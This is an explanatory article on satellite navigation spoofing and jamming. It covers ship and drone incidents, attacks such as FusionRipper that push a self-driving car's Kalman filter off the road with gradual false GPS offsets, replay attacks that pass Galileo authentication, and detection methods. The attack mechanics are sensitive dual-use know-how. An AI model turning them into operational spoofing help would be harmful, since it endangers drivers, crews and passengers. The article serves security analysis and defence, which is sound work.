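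An attacker can falsify this position by broadcasting identifiers copied from routers in another place. Suppose a phone receives four equally strong identifiers, three from local routers and one copied from a router 400 kilometres away. Averaging the four routers' recorded locations would shift the phone's estimated position by 100 kilometres, but a service that discards the distant router would still locate the phone correctly. An attacker is therefore most likely to succeed where there are few genuine networks.

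Wi-Fi positions aren't fully independent of satellite positions. If phones with spoofed satellite positions report nearby routers at a false location, a service that doesn't check the reports could add those errors to its database. Wi-Fi and satellite positioning would then both give the same wrong position.

False satellite signals have already affected ordinary phone apps. Haaretz's *Israel Ramps Up GPS Jamming to Thwart Hezbollah, Hamas Drone Attacks* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the navigation app Waze notified people around Haifa that they were approaching Israel's northern border. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *GPS spoofing affecting civilians in the Middle East* (2024) describes devices that falsely showed they were at Beirut's airport, as well as disruption to dating and food delivery apps. Many of these phones must also have been within range of Wi-Fi networks, but a second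 source of location helps only if the software compares it with the satellite position.

A person who controls the phone can falsify its position without a radio. An app normally gets the phone's coordinates from the operating system. For testing, Android lets a developer choose another app to supply invented coordinates. Android marks these as artificial, but someone who modifies the operating system can remove the mark. A geographic prior would then process the invented coordinates like real ones.

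In such cases the owner is usually trying to deceive a service, such as a game or a delivery company, and knows the true position. Some ship operators do something similar with the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which all large ships must broadcast their identity and position. Raymaker and colleagues describe a sanctioned oil tanker, the *Hyperion*, whose broadcasts placed it inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed no such error. They found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that had probably falsified their own broadcasts, depending on how strictly they defined an anomaly. Switching AIS off would also hide a ship, but insurers and ports are suspicious of ships that stop broadcasting.

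### Drone geofencing

A drone with geofencing compares its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones (Fortune, 2015), so a false position can directly determine what the drone does. DJI, the Chinese drone maker that introduced geofencing in 2013, said that for some of these zones, a drone disabled its motors before takeoff or stopped at the boundary if it was already in the air.

A drone that receives a false position placing it at an airport can treat its location as a restricted zone. According to C4ADS, it would then land immediately or try to fly to what it calculates to be unrestricted airspace. It would follow the map entry even if its camera clearly showed an empty field.

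C4ADS argues that Russia used spoofing to keep drones away. It found 9,883 cases between February 2016 and November 2018 in which ships near Russia and Crimea reported positions at civilian airports. At remote sites such as Arkhangelsk and Vladivostok, the spoofing coincided with visits by President Putin, which fits an effort to protect him from drones. However, the evidence consists of ships' positions, so it doesn't show how any drone responded.

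The same explanation is less certain for Israel. *Israel GPS spoofing for Defense also affecting civilian planes* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, April 2024) suggested that false positions at Beirut airport might exploit the way commercial drones freeze near airports. That September, Humphreys called the chosen locations "fairly arbitrary". Some devices were falsely located at an industrial estate in Cairo, where a rule that freezes drones near airports would have no obvious effect.

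DJI has since removed most of this weakness by turning its no-fly zones into warnings. The change applied in the UK and several EU countries from January 2024, and DJI (2025) announced it for the United States from January 13, 2025. A second announcement, DJI (2025), extended it to all remaining countries from November 17, 2025, with farm drones to follow from December. An updated drone near an airport now warns its pilot but can still take off. Drones that have not received the update may still enforce no-fly zones, as may those of other manufacturers.

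| False position | Geofence that blocks flight | Geofence that only warns |
|---|---|---|
| At an airport, when the drone is elsewhere | The drone refuses to fly or lands | The pilot sees a false warning and can ignore it |
| Elsewhere, when the drone is at an airport | The drone flies where it should not | The pilot gets no warning |

DJI said it made the change because pilots, not manufacturers, are responsible for where they fly. It did not mention spoofing. According to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025), the old system also blocked pilots with official permission, who sometimes waited days for an unlock code. A false position at an airport can no longer ground an updated drone, but the drone also no longer blocks pilots who enter real airport zones by mistake.

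### Measuring spoofing at sea

Ships provide most of the public evidence on spoofing because AIS broadcasts the positions their receivers calculate, whether true or false. Raymaker and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, searched the broadcasts of more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their method has four steps:

1. A program predicts each ship's next position from its speed and heading. It flags any reported position that lies more than five kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or is on land.
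2. If at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window have flags, the program records an episode, which ends after two hours without any.
3. It draws a line from the ship's last normal position before the episode to the first one afterwards, and looks for areas where many ships' lines cross.
4. It discards ships that had problems alone, because a faulty transmitter or a dishonest owner could explain them.

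The first two steps found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, about 0.7% of the total. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. The last two steps produced 31 zones, of which 22 show strong evidence of spoofing. For 13 of these, Raymaker and colleagues also cite outside evidence, such as news reports of spoofing in the area. For the other nine, including zones in the Gulf of Mexico and near the Canary Islands, the only evidence is the pattern of the false positions.

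The study counts the Strait of Hormuz as confirmed partly because of interference there more than a year later, which is weaker evidence than a report from the same weeks. But ordinary reception errors don't seem to explain the zones. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, where nobody had reported spoofing, the program flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships in the typical port and no more than 1% in any port.

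Raymaker and colleagues rule out jamming because it normally makes a receiver lose its position, whereas these ships reported positions that formed circles, straight lines or a single point. That argument is strong for regular shapes shared by many ships but weaker for the five zones with irregular jumps, three of which the study counts among the 22.

The study probably underestimates spoofing, since it excludes errors below five kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and attacks on a single ship. It would have missed the drift that misled the yacht's captain. The 0.7% is also a worldwide figure, so it's a poor guide for a device in one of the zones. In the Black Sea alone, between 902 and 2,297 ships were affected.

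### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

On May 10, 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah on its way from Sudan, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Nobody was hurt, but the ship was stuck for more than five weeks.

The ship's AIS record contains clear signs of false positions. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) notes large jumps before the accident, including one to a place 80 kilometres inland. Raymaker and colleagues also found a straight false track in the record, at the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, as tracks near Port Sudan from January 2025. The match is to within about one metre, so a coincidence is very unlikely. On January 21, at least a dozen ships near Port Sudan made the same false movement at overlapping times.

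*Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) quotes a ship-tracking company's analysis, which describes fake signals that gave the crew a wrong position. This is spoofing, although the analysis and some reports call the cause of the grounding jamming.

It is less clear how the false positions led to the grounding. AIS data record the position the ship broadcast but not what the crew saw or did. A position 80 kilometres inland is obviously wrong, but a straight track at sea could look real enough to follow. The crew may have trusted a false position, or recognised it as false and then misjudged the true one.

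### Interference in 2026

Late on January 29, 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported that they had lost GPS. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) also identifies position jumps in the AIS records of at least seven ships. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and another ship stopped transmitting for nearly an hour. The disturbance covered more than 100 miles, but all the ships reached port safely.

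The minutes of the local harbour safety committee describe "GPS outages" and name a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley and Goward consider the jumps consistent with spoofing, but they also allow for other kinds of disruption. The erratic jumps lasted only a few minutes, and a receiver can also produce them when jamming makes it lose its satellites. The official account therefore doesn't establish that anyone transmitted false positions. Raymaker and colleagues' method would not have recorded jumps this short.

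The evidence for spoofing is much stronger in the Persian Gulf. JMIC (2026) reported increased GPS interference in the Strait of Hormuz on February 5, before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Soon after the attack, Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, counted more than 1,100 affected ships in 24 hours. Their reported positions included airports and a nuclear power plant. Receivers that had only lost their signal would not place ships at the same false locations, which points to spoofing, although Windward calls it jamming.

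Other counts differ because they cover different ships and areas. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted only cargo-carrying vessels and found 655 affected off three ports in the United Arab Emirates, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf*. Windward's figure for March 7 was more than 1,650 across a wider region, according to Defense Mirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz*.

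Windward had already counted about 1,600 affected vessels, including small craft, over a weekend in June 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025). At the peak, nearly a quarter of all vessels in the region had problems at least once in 24 hours. The problem continued into November 2026, when it affected up to 1,000 ships a day, according to Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026), which also describes companies retraining crews in traditional navigation. None of these counts covers vehicles on land, such as Abu Dhabi's driverless taxis.

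Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz fell from 120 crossings on February 26 to five on March 4. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* attributes the drop to rocket and drone attacks as well as interference. False tracks can also distort traffic figures. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported on March 10 that ships near the Emirates appeared to be sailing towards the strait in straight lines when they were not.

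A disturbance over the Netherlands on November 9, 2026, looks more like jamming. It affected dozens of aircraft, including seven on approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which all landed safely with help from controllers. Dutch air traffic control called deliberate jamming plausible. *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (RNTF, 2026), published by a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, blames Russian warships, but the Dutch statement it cites does not name a source. Jamming may have had worse results in the United States, where a report blames military jamming for a plane crash, according to *US military GPS jamming caused plane crash in New Mexico, report says* (Combs, 2026).

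The range of a transmitter usually limits how many devices it can affect. Raymaker and colleagues calculate that a transmitter on land can reach ships about 26 to 64 kilometres away before the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. One on an aircraft can reach farther, and one on a satellite farther still. TechSpot reports that experts warned in June 2026 that transmissions from Russian satellites had briefly disrupted GPS across Europe.

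According to Humphreys, by April 2024 major airlines were advising pilots to disconnect GPS from their other systems long before reaching a conflict area. Those systems then receive no GPS position instead of a possibly false one, which is safer as long as the aircraft has another way to navigate.

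## Satellite positions combined with other sensors

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* that an ordinary satellite position can be about 10 metres off, even without interference. That is the width of several lanes. Their system, built at the Chinese technology company Baidu, combines three sources to locate a vehicle to within centimetres.

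One source of a car's position is GNSS with corrections. A fixed receiver at a surveyed spot measures the current errors in the satellite signals, and the car removes them from its own measurements. This works best under open sky, because buildings and trees block or reflect the signals.

The car also has motion sensors, which measure its acceleration and turning 200 times a second. Adding up these measurements gives the car's movement since its last known position. Radio interference doesn't affect the sensors, but small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimated position off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

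The third source is lidar matched to an HD map. Baidu's map divides the ground into small cells and stores each cell's height and how strongly it reflects laser light. The program slides the latest lidar scan over the map and scores how well it fits at each position. The uncertainty of the lidar position is low if one position fits far better than its neighbours, and high if many fit about equally well.

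Wan and colleagues tested the system with and without GNSS. The table gives the typical (root mean square) horizontal error.

| | Regular roads, 48 km | Roads with weak satellite signals, 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and motion sensors | 7.5 cm | 7.0 cm |
| Lidar, motion sensors and GNSS | 5.4 cm | 7.3 cm |

GNSS adds little on average, but it matters when the map is out of date. In one of Baidu's examples, an old map ruined the lidar match and GNSS kept the combined position accurate.

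### One step of a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter is the usual way to combine these sources. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, counted 18 papers on such systems at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and 14 of them used one. The filter stores an estimate *x* and its variance *P*, which is the square of the standard deviation. A full system estimates position, speed, orientation and sensor errors together, but a single number, the car's sideways position in its lane, is enough to explain the method:

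1. **Prediction.** The filter moves *x* by the distance that the motion sensors indicate. It also adds a small amount to *P*, because the motion sensors are imperfect.
2. **Innovation.** A new reading *z* arrives, with variance *R*. The innovation is the difference between the reading and the prediction, *z − x*.
3. **Outlier test.** The filter calculates *(z − x)² / (P + R)* and discards the reading if the result is above a fixed limit, called a gate.
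4. **Gain.** The weight of the new reading is *K = P / (P + R)*. It is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the reading, and close to 0 in the opposite case.
5. **Update.** The new estimate is *x + K(z − x)*, and its variance is *(1 − K)P*.

A gate of 6.63 accepts 99% of genuine readings if their errors are normally distributed and the filter's *P* and *R* are correct.

Suppose that the prediction is exactly right but a spoofed GNSS reading is 0.5 metres off. The reading has a stated standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so *R* is 0.01. The result depends on the filter's own uncertainty. (These numbers are invented.)

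| | Filter uncertainty 0.2 m | Filter uncertainty 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Test value | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5.0 | 0.25 / 0.0125 = 20 |
| Decision at a gate of 6.63 | Accept | Reject |
| Gain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Movement of the estimate | 0.4 m | None |

The same false reading moves one car's estimate by 0.4 metres and has no effect on the other's. High uncertainty weakens the protection in two ways, since it lets larger errors through the gate and also gives them more weight. The farthest that a single reading can move the estimate is

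*√gate × P / √(P + R)*

which is 46 centimetres for the uncertain filter and 6 centimetres for the other. The filter's uncertainty is four times as large, but the possible damage is eight times as large.

A stricter gate gives limited extra protection. Shen and colleagues give 3.84 as the usual limit, which accepts 95% of genuine readings. This limit would reject the reading in the example, but a slightly smaller error would pass and could still move the uncertain filter's estimate by 35 centimetres. The filter would also discard one genuine reading in 20 instead of one in 100.

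The next lidar reading may not correct the error. The filter treats the false reading as genuine, so its variance after the update is only 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, an uncertainty of about 9 centimetres. If the lidar then reports the true position, 0.4 metres away, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the test value is 0.16 / (0.008 + 0.0025), or about 15, and the filter rejects the correct reading as an outlier.

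### FusionRipper and the take-over effect

Shen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, looked for this failure in the fusion software of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. Before their study, engineers generally believed that combining sensors could defeat GPS spoofing in practice.

They concentrated on sideways errors. Apollo steers towards the centre of the lane, so a false sideways shift in its estimated position moves the real car the other way, as it did the yacht. The researchers studied attacks that drive the car off the road, which takes a deviation of about 0.9 metres on a local road and 1.9 metres on a highway, and attacks that push it into the oncoming lane, which takes about 2.4 and 2.9 metres. Obstacle detection didn't prevent either deviation, because Apollo relied only on its estimated position to tell whether it was leaving its lane.

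The researchers searched for the most damaging false positions in every 10-second stretch of a four-minute drive recorded in California. In 76% of the stretches, even these could not push the car off a local road. Five lidar positions arrived between each pair of GPS positions and corrected the small errors before they built up.

However, the deviation exceeded two metres in 14% of the stretches. In these cases it grew exponentially, until the lidar positions were so far from the estimate that the filter rejected them as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect, because GPS then controls the estimate. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of driverless vehicles, also lists GNSS dominating the fusion as a condition for this kind of attack.

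High initial uncertainty in the filter and high uncertainty in the lidar position had the strongest statistical link with a take-over. On simulated data without sensor noise, the deviation never exceeded 8 centimetres. Ordinary noise and imperfect map matching therefore create the opportunity for an attack.

An attacker outside the car can't see the filter's uncertainty. In the FusionRipper attack, the attacker first spoofs the GPS position by a small, constant offset and watches the car. If the car drifts unusually far from the centre of its lane, the filter is probably giving GPS a lot of weight, and the attacker then increases the offset rapidly.

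Shen and colleagues tested the attack on six recorded drives, starting it at each possible moment. When allowed two minutes, the attack shifted the position estimate far enough to drive the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. On the Californian drive, random false positions succeeded in only 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts respectively, so the filter does protect against a careless attacker.

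These success rates come from trying many combinations of attack settings on each recording and keeping the best. When the researchers chose the settings using other drives instead, the success rates averaged 84% and 81%. An attacker who can't practise on the same stretch of road should expect results closer to these averages.

### What the recordings and simulations leave open

In these tests, Shen and colleagues changed the GPS positions in recorded data instead of transmitting false signals, citing the cost and legal restrictions of real spoofing. They assumed an attacker could precisely control the position the receiver calculated and track the moving car to within centimetres. When they tripled the expected errors, the attack's average success rate on the Californian drive fell to 84% for forcing the car off the road and 74% for forcing it into the oncoming lane.

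Five of the six recordings also had no HD map that Apollo could use, so the researchers replaced the lidar match with one that always gave the true position. They expected this to make the attack harder, which is plausible because correct positions pull the estimate back. But only one recording, a four-minute drive, tested the attack with real lidar errors.

The car in a recording also can't respond to the attack, so Shen and colleagues calculated how Apollo would have steered and adjusted the recorded sensor data to match. With this adjustment, the success rates on the Californian drive were 97% and 94%, compared with 98% and 97% without it. They also ran the complete Apollo system in a driving simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another.

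It's also unclear how far the results apply to other companies, since Waymo and others may use different designs. Apollo's was the only commercial-quality fusion software available to the public. The attack succeeded every time on two other Kalman filters, but these were built for general robotics and accurate only to one to two metres. Even random false positions usually defeated them, so the attack's success on them is weak evidence about a well-tuned car.

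### The researchers' advice

As a short-term measure, Shen and colleagues recommend using a camera to check the car's estimated position against the lane markings. If the car leaves its lane while its estimated position stays in the centre, it has a localisation problem, whatever the cause. Many ordinary cars already detect lanes, but the version of Apollo available at the time used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras.

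A check against lane markings has to allow for intended lane changes and worn markings, and an attacker might also alter the markings. Detecting the attack doesn't give the car its correct position. If the car responds by stopping, it may stop in a highway lane because it can't reliably locate the shoulder.

Feeding the camera-based position into the filter wouldn't fully solve the problem, since the filter could reject that position as an outlier too, so the check needs to stay outside the filter. Shen and colleagues also suggest improving lidar matching and the detection of false satellite signals, but in 2020 they considered neither a complete solution.

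### The effect of acceleration and turning

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between take-overs and the motion sensors' readings. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues challenged that finding in *The Ghost Navigator*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They simulated a car with almost no sensor noise to isolate the effect of its movement.

The weight of the GPS position rose as the car accelerated harder. Wan and colleagues' equations for Baidu's filter help to explain this, because they multiply any error in the car's orientation by its acceleration. If the estimated heading is wrong by half a degree while the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the filter assigns a small part of that acceleration to the wrong direction, causing a sideways error of 22 centimetres after five seconds. This error doesn't arise at a constant speed. A filter that allows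 for this error assigns more uncertainty to its prediction during acceleration, which raises *P* and therefore the gain.

When the simulated car drove at a constant 2 metres per second, raising its rate of turn from 3 to 12 degrees per second changed the deviation by less than 2% on average. Turning combined with higher speed had a much larger effect, with deviations up to 31% above the expected value.

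Speed also changed the effect of a false offset on a straight road. The same offset moved the estimate 21% less than expected at 1 metre per second, but 15% more at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Above that speed, the excess levelled off at just under 17%.

The velocity reported by the GPS receiver may explain the effect of speed. Baidu's filter uses this velocity as well as the GPS position. In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed velocity from their own filter, and the deviation was about 17% above the expected value at every acceleration they tried. The velocity reading therefore seems to limit the effect of a false position at low speeds, but less so as the car goes faster. These simulations falsified only the position. A fake signal transmitted to a real car would probably falsify the velocity too, so speed could have a different effect on the road.

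Both studies can be right. Shen and colleagues looked for patterns in one ordinary drive, where changes in sensor noise may have hidden the effect of motion. Zhang and colleagues kept the noise almost constant. Their result matters for security because anyone outside the car can see it pull away from a traffic light but can't see the filter's uncertainty.

### How much more effective the newer attack is

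Zhang and colleagues then timed attacks to begin while the car was accelerating or driving at a steady speed, and compared these attacks with FusionRipper on a recorded Baidu drive.

| | Timed by the car's motion | FusionRipper |
|---|---|---|
| Off the road, success | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| Off the road, average time | 16.6 s | 20.2 s |
| Oncoming lane, success | 73.5% | 45.5% |
| Oncoming lane, average time | 21.8 s | 24.5 s |

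The new attack was also more predictable. None of its successful attempts took longer than 32 seconds, while some of FusionRipper's took nearly 80.

Part of FusionRipper's lower success rate may come from the test setup rather than the attack. Zhang and colleagues tripled the expected errors for both attacks. When Shen and colleagues did the same in their own study, which used a different setup, FusionRipper succeeded in 84% and 74% of attempts, almost the same as the newer attack in the table. Zhang and colleagues also report success rates of up to 98% on this drive, but only at moments they selected because earlier attempts had worked best then.

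Unlike Shen and colleagues, they also tested a real vehicle, a small driverless chassis running Apollo on a closed road. It left its path and hit the kerb, both on a straight road and in a turn. This confirms that a real vehicle's steering also follows a false position estimate. But the vehicle travelled at only 1 to 4 metres per second (at most about 14 km/h), and the researchers inserted the false positions into its software instead of transmitting them. The test therefore doesn't show whether a radio attack would work at normal driving speeds.

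As a defence, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the GPS and lidar positions directly. The comparison can use the same kind of test as the filter, but with the two sensors' variances:

*(GPS position − lidar position)² / (GPS variance + lidar variance)*

The calculation no longer includes the filter's uncertainty, so a take-over can't distort the result. With the earlier 0.5-metre error and a lidar uncertainty of 5 centimetres, the value is 20 and the system raises an alarm. If the lidar uncertainty is 20 centimetres, the value is only 5 and the error goes undetected. Like any consistency check between two sources, this one also can't show which source is wrong.

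A false track is even harder to detect when it matches the car's actual movements and the road network. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a spoofer can evade these filters with such a track. The paper is part of a newer line of work that trains AI models to detect spoofing.

### Autogo's driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi

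Satellite interference from the Iran war gave Autogo, a driverless taxi operator in Abu Dhabi, a practical reason to deal with unreliable GPS. Autogo runs its taxis with Baidu's taxi service, Apollo Go, according to TechNode's *Baidu backed Apollo Go starts public driverless taxi service in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In March 2026, a director at Autogo's parent company, K2, told The National, an Emirati newspaper, that the cars compare GPS with their cameras, lidar and other sensors. He said that if the cars detect an anomaly, they discard the false signal and use the remaining sensors to keep an accurate position. He also said that safety "hasn't been a question at all for us."

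This statement makes two claims, with different evidence for each. Baidu's own tests give good support to the claim that the cars can hold their position without GPS, since the typical error on regular roads rose only from 5.4 to 7.5 centimetres. But those tests used an early version of the software and were not run on Abu Dhabi's roads. Wan and colleagues showed only videos for tunnels, because they had no reliable measurement of the car's true position to compare with.

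Baidu's lidar matching starts from a rough position and searches the map around it. A car that starts up during interference would need to get that rough position from a source other than satellites, such as a record of where it parked.

There is much less public evidence that the cars recognise false GPS signals. The National's reporter took one ride, during which the safety officer on board never touched the steering wheel. K2 also said the cars had completed tens of thousands of kilometres of testing and that control-centre staff could override their decisions. The article gives no figures for how many GPS readings the cars rejected, how many false ones they accepted, or how far off their estimated positions were.

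The claim is still plausible for the kind of interference then common in the Gulf, which placed ships at distant airports. A false position 10 kilometres away would fail the outlier test even if the filter's uncertainty had grown to 100 metres, since the test value would be about 10,000. FusionRipper and its successor instead add small errors when the filter is least able to reject them. A car could therefore drive safely through months of regional interference and still be vulnerable to a targeted attack.

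It isn't publicly known whether Autogo's cars have the weakness that Shen and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues report that Apollo's public releases used the same fusion component from version 2.0 to version 10.0, but the commercial taxis may run different software or have extra checks.

The continued service is also weak evidence. After the war began, Yicai Global's *China's Top Three Robotaxi Firms Suspend Some Services in Middle East* reported that Apollo Go had paused testing across the Emirates but that its commercial service in Abu Dhabi was running normally. The title of S&P Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go resumes driverless ride-hailing in Dubai and Abu Dhabi* suggests that the Abu Dhabi service also stopped at some point. Neither report gives data on how the cars handled false positions.

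Autogo could test its claim without transmitting anything. It could add slowly growing errors to the GPS positions in recordings of its own drives and measure how far the estimate moves before the software rejects the altered positions. Recordings in which the car is accelerating and the lidar match is poor would be the most informative.

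## Authenticating satellite signals and detecting false ones

A Kalman filter's outlier test compares each position calculated from satellite signals with the filter's own estimate, which an attacker can gradually shift. To avoid this weakness, the receiver can check whether the data in the signal came from a real satellite, and the vehicle can check whether changes in its satellite-based position match the movement measured by its wheel sensors and cameras.

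### How Galileo authenticates its data

Galileo was the first satellite navigation system to offer authentication to the general public. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) has been operational since July 24, 2025, after a public test phase that began in November 2021. The free service authenticates the data a receiver needs to calculate its position, such as the satellites' orbits and clock corrections.

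The signal has little room for this. According to Fernandez-Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, a satellite can send only 40 bits of authentication data every two seconds, so a standard 512-bit digital signature would take 26 seconds. OSNMA instead protects the data with 40-bit tags, each calculated from the data and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can check a tag but can also forge one, so Galileo releases the key only after it has sent the tag. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication*, describe the sequence, which takes three blocks of 30 seconds:

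1. The satellite sends its navigation data. The receiver can use them at once but can't check them yet.
2. The satellite sends the tag for those data.
3. The satellite sends the key. The receiver uses it to calculate the tag from the stored data, and compares the result with the tag it received.

A forger who changes the data has to send a matching tag in the second block, while the key is still secret. A random guess at the tag has about one chance in a trillion of being right.

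The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. Galileo's operators create a chain of keys, making each one by hashing the one before it. Hashing is a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Galileo releases the keys in the opposite order, so a receiver can hash a new key and check that the result matches the last key released, but nobody can work out the next key. The first key released carries an ordinary digital signature.

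For this to work, the receiver's clock must be accurate to within 30 seconds, or within 300 seconds in a slower mode that releases the key later. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for a key to become public, use it to forge data and tags, and send them to a receiver whose clock is slow.

### Genuine data with false arrival times

OSNMA authenticates the satellites' data but not how long their signals took to arrive. An attacker can record genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another, with the data, tags and keys intact. Since the rebroadcast delays all the signals equally, the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's recording antenna.

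Wang and colleagues tested such replays on a commercial receiver with OSNMA, and the signals passed authentication. The attack worked on a receiver that had just started and on one already tracking genuine satellites. In the second case, switching to the replayed signals damaged a message and interrupted authentication, which resumed once complete messages arrived.

The researchers also forged data with keys that Galileo had already released, which let them choose any position for the receiver to compute. This required falsifying the receiver's clock, so a trustworthy independent clock should prevent it. The evidence for this attack is weaker because they tested it only on a software receiver, after the commercial one did not recognise their simulated signals.

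OSNMA still makes attacks harder. An attacker can't predict the tags and keys, and so can't prepare a convincing signal in advance. A simple replay also gives little control over the false position. To move that position in small steps, as FusionRipper does, an attacker would have to separate the satellites' signals and delay each one differently, which Wang and colleagues call extremely complex in practice. Other researchers have shifted the timing of signals without changing their data, but they tested this on receivers without OSNMA.

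The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that can't endanger people, unless certified or otherwise approved systems supplement it, so a driverless car can't rely on OSNMA alone. The service doesn't guarantee that a calculated position is genuine, and the EU has no current plans to certify receivers.

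### Field tests and adoption

The European Space Agency took test vehicles to Norway's Jammertest exercise before Galileo's OSNMA authentication service became operational. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine navigation messages from maliciously modified ones, which are the kind of attack OSNMA should stop. ESA gives no error rates and does not mention replayed signals.

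More than 20 receiver models, including some for cars, drones and robots, now support OSNMA, according to EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service. Under the main legal requirement, lorries and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 need a tachograph with OSNMA to record driving times. In these vehicles, the person with a reason to falsify the position may be the owner or driver.

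IoT Insider reports that OSNMA was largely limited to expensive receivers with high power consumption until the company Qualinx built it into a low-power chip for wearables, sensors and drones. Qualinx planned to begin mass production in the second half of 2026.

ESA says many existing receivers need only a software update to use Galileo's new authentication. But *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* states that most driverless vehicles in use have hardware that can't process it. Both statements may be true, since an update helps only if the receiver already processes Galileo's messages and its manufacturer still supports it.

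Many receivers also combine Galileo with GPS, which had no such protection when Wang and colleagues published their study in January 2025. Engineers have designed Chimera, an authentication protocol for civilian GPS signals. The Galileo programme also plans to broadcast authentication for GPS data, but Fernandez-Hernandez does not expect this until after 2027. It would not help the ships and aircraft that receive only GPS, because the authentication tags would arrive through Galileo's signal.

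### The planned check on arrival times

Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) will authenticate the signal used to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes its main parts, which work together as follows:

1. The satellites transmit an encrypted code in a separate frequency band.
2. A server publishes pieces of this code on the internet, encrypted with OSNMA keys that Galileo has not yet released.
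3. The receiver downloads these pieces and records the satellite signal.
4. When Galileo releases the key, the receiver decrypts a piece of the code and looks for it in the recording. The point where it matches gives the signal's arrival time.

An attacker can't generate the code in advance, and the receiver doesn't have to store any secrets. However, a replayed signal would still contain the genuine code but arrive late. To notice a delay of a few microseconds, the receiver would need a far more accurate clock than OSNMA requires. A car would also have acted on the position before the check was complete.

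Tests of the encryption began on December 3, 2025, and the plan was to extend it to all but three Galileo satellites during 2026. Fernandez-Hernandez expects the first public service after 2027. Galileo's second-generation satellites will also authenticate arrival times.

### Comparing satellite positions with the vehicle's movement

A vehicle can detect some false positions with any GNSS receiver. Its wheel rotation gives the distance it travelled between two position readings, and its motion sensors give the direction. A detector subtracts this movement from the movement between the two GNSS positions.

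As an invented example, suppose a car drives north while an attacker shifts its reported position east by half a metre per second. If ordinary errors also have a standard deviation of half a metre, the gap after one second is unremarkable. After 16 seconds, the false drift adds up to 8 metres, while independent ordinary errors would add up to a standard deviation of 0.5 × √16 = 2 metres. A detector that adds up the gaps can therefore find an attack that is too small to detect from any single reading.

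Some ordinary errors don't cancel out with this method. If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and its heading sensor is wrong by two degrees, the estimated movement is off by 15 × sin 2°, or about half a metre to the side every second, and the detector can't distinguish this fault from the attack.

Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, tried to detect small repeated shifts in GPS position, using recordings of ordinary driving around San Francisco. A small neural network predicts the car's movement from its speed and heading. They set a fixed limit of 1.79 metres, the largest gap between prediction and GPS in normal driving. They then edited the recorded positions in steps of 1.41 metres, moving the false position about 141 metres without any step reaching the limit.

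To catch this, the detector keeps a running average of the gaps and raises an alarm when a new gap is more than five standard deviations from it. Only readings that pass the test update the average. The researchers call this adaptive clustering, although with a single cluster it amounts to a moving limit. Across four types of simulated attack, accuracy ranged from 98.4% to 99.96%, and the detector passed 98.6% to 100% of normal readings.

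The figures for small repeated shifts can't all be right. Overall accuracy has to lie between the share of false readings detected (100%) and the share of normal readings passed (99.2%), but it is reported as 98.4%. The shifts were also close to the fixed limit, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would detect a drift of a few centimetres at a time.

### A detector for gradual drift

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) uses a liquid neural network, which updates its memory faster or slower depending on its input. For each reading, the program divides the gap in movement by its usual variation. It then calculates how the gap is changing and adds any excess over the normal level to a running total. The network turns these values into a probability of spoofing, and the system raises an alarm when that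 probability is at least 60% for eight readings in a row.

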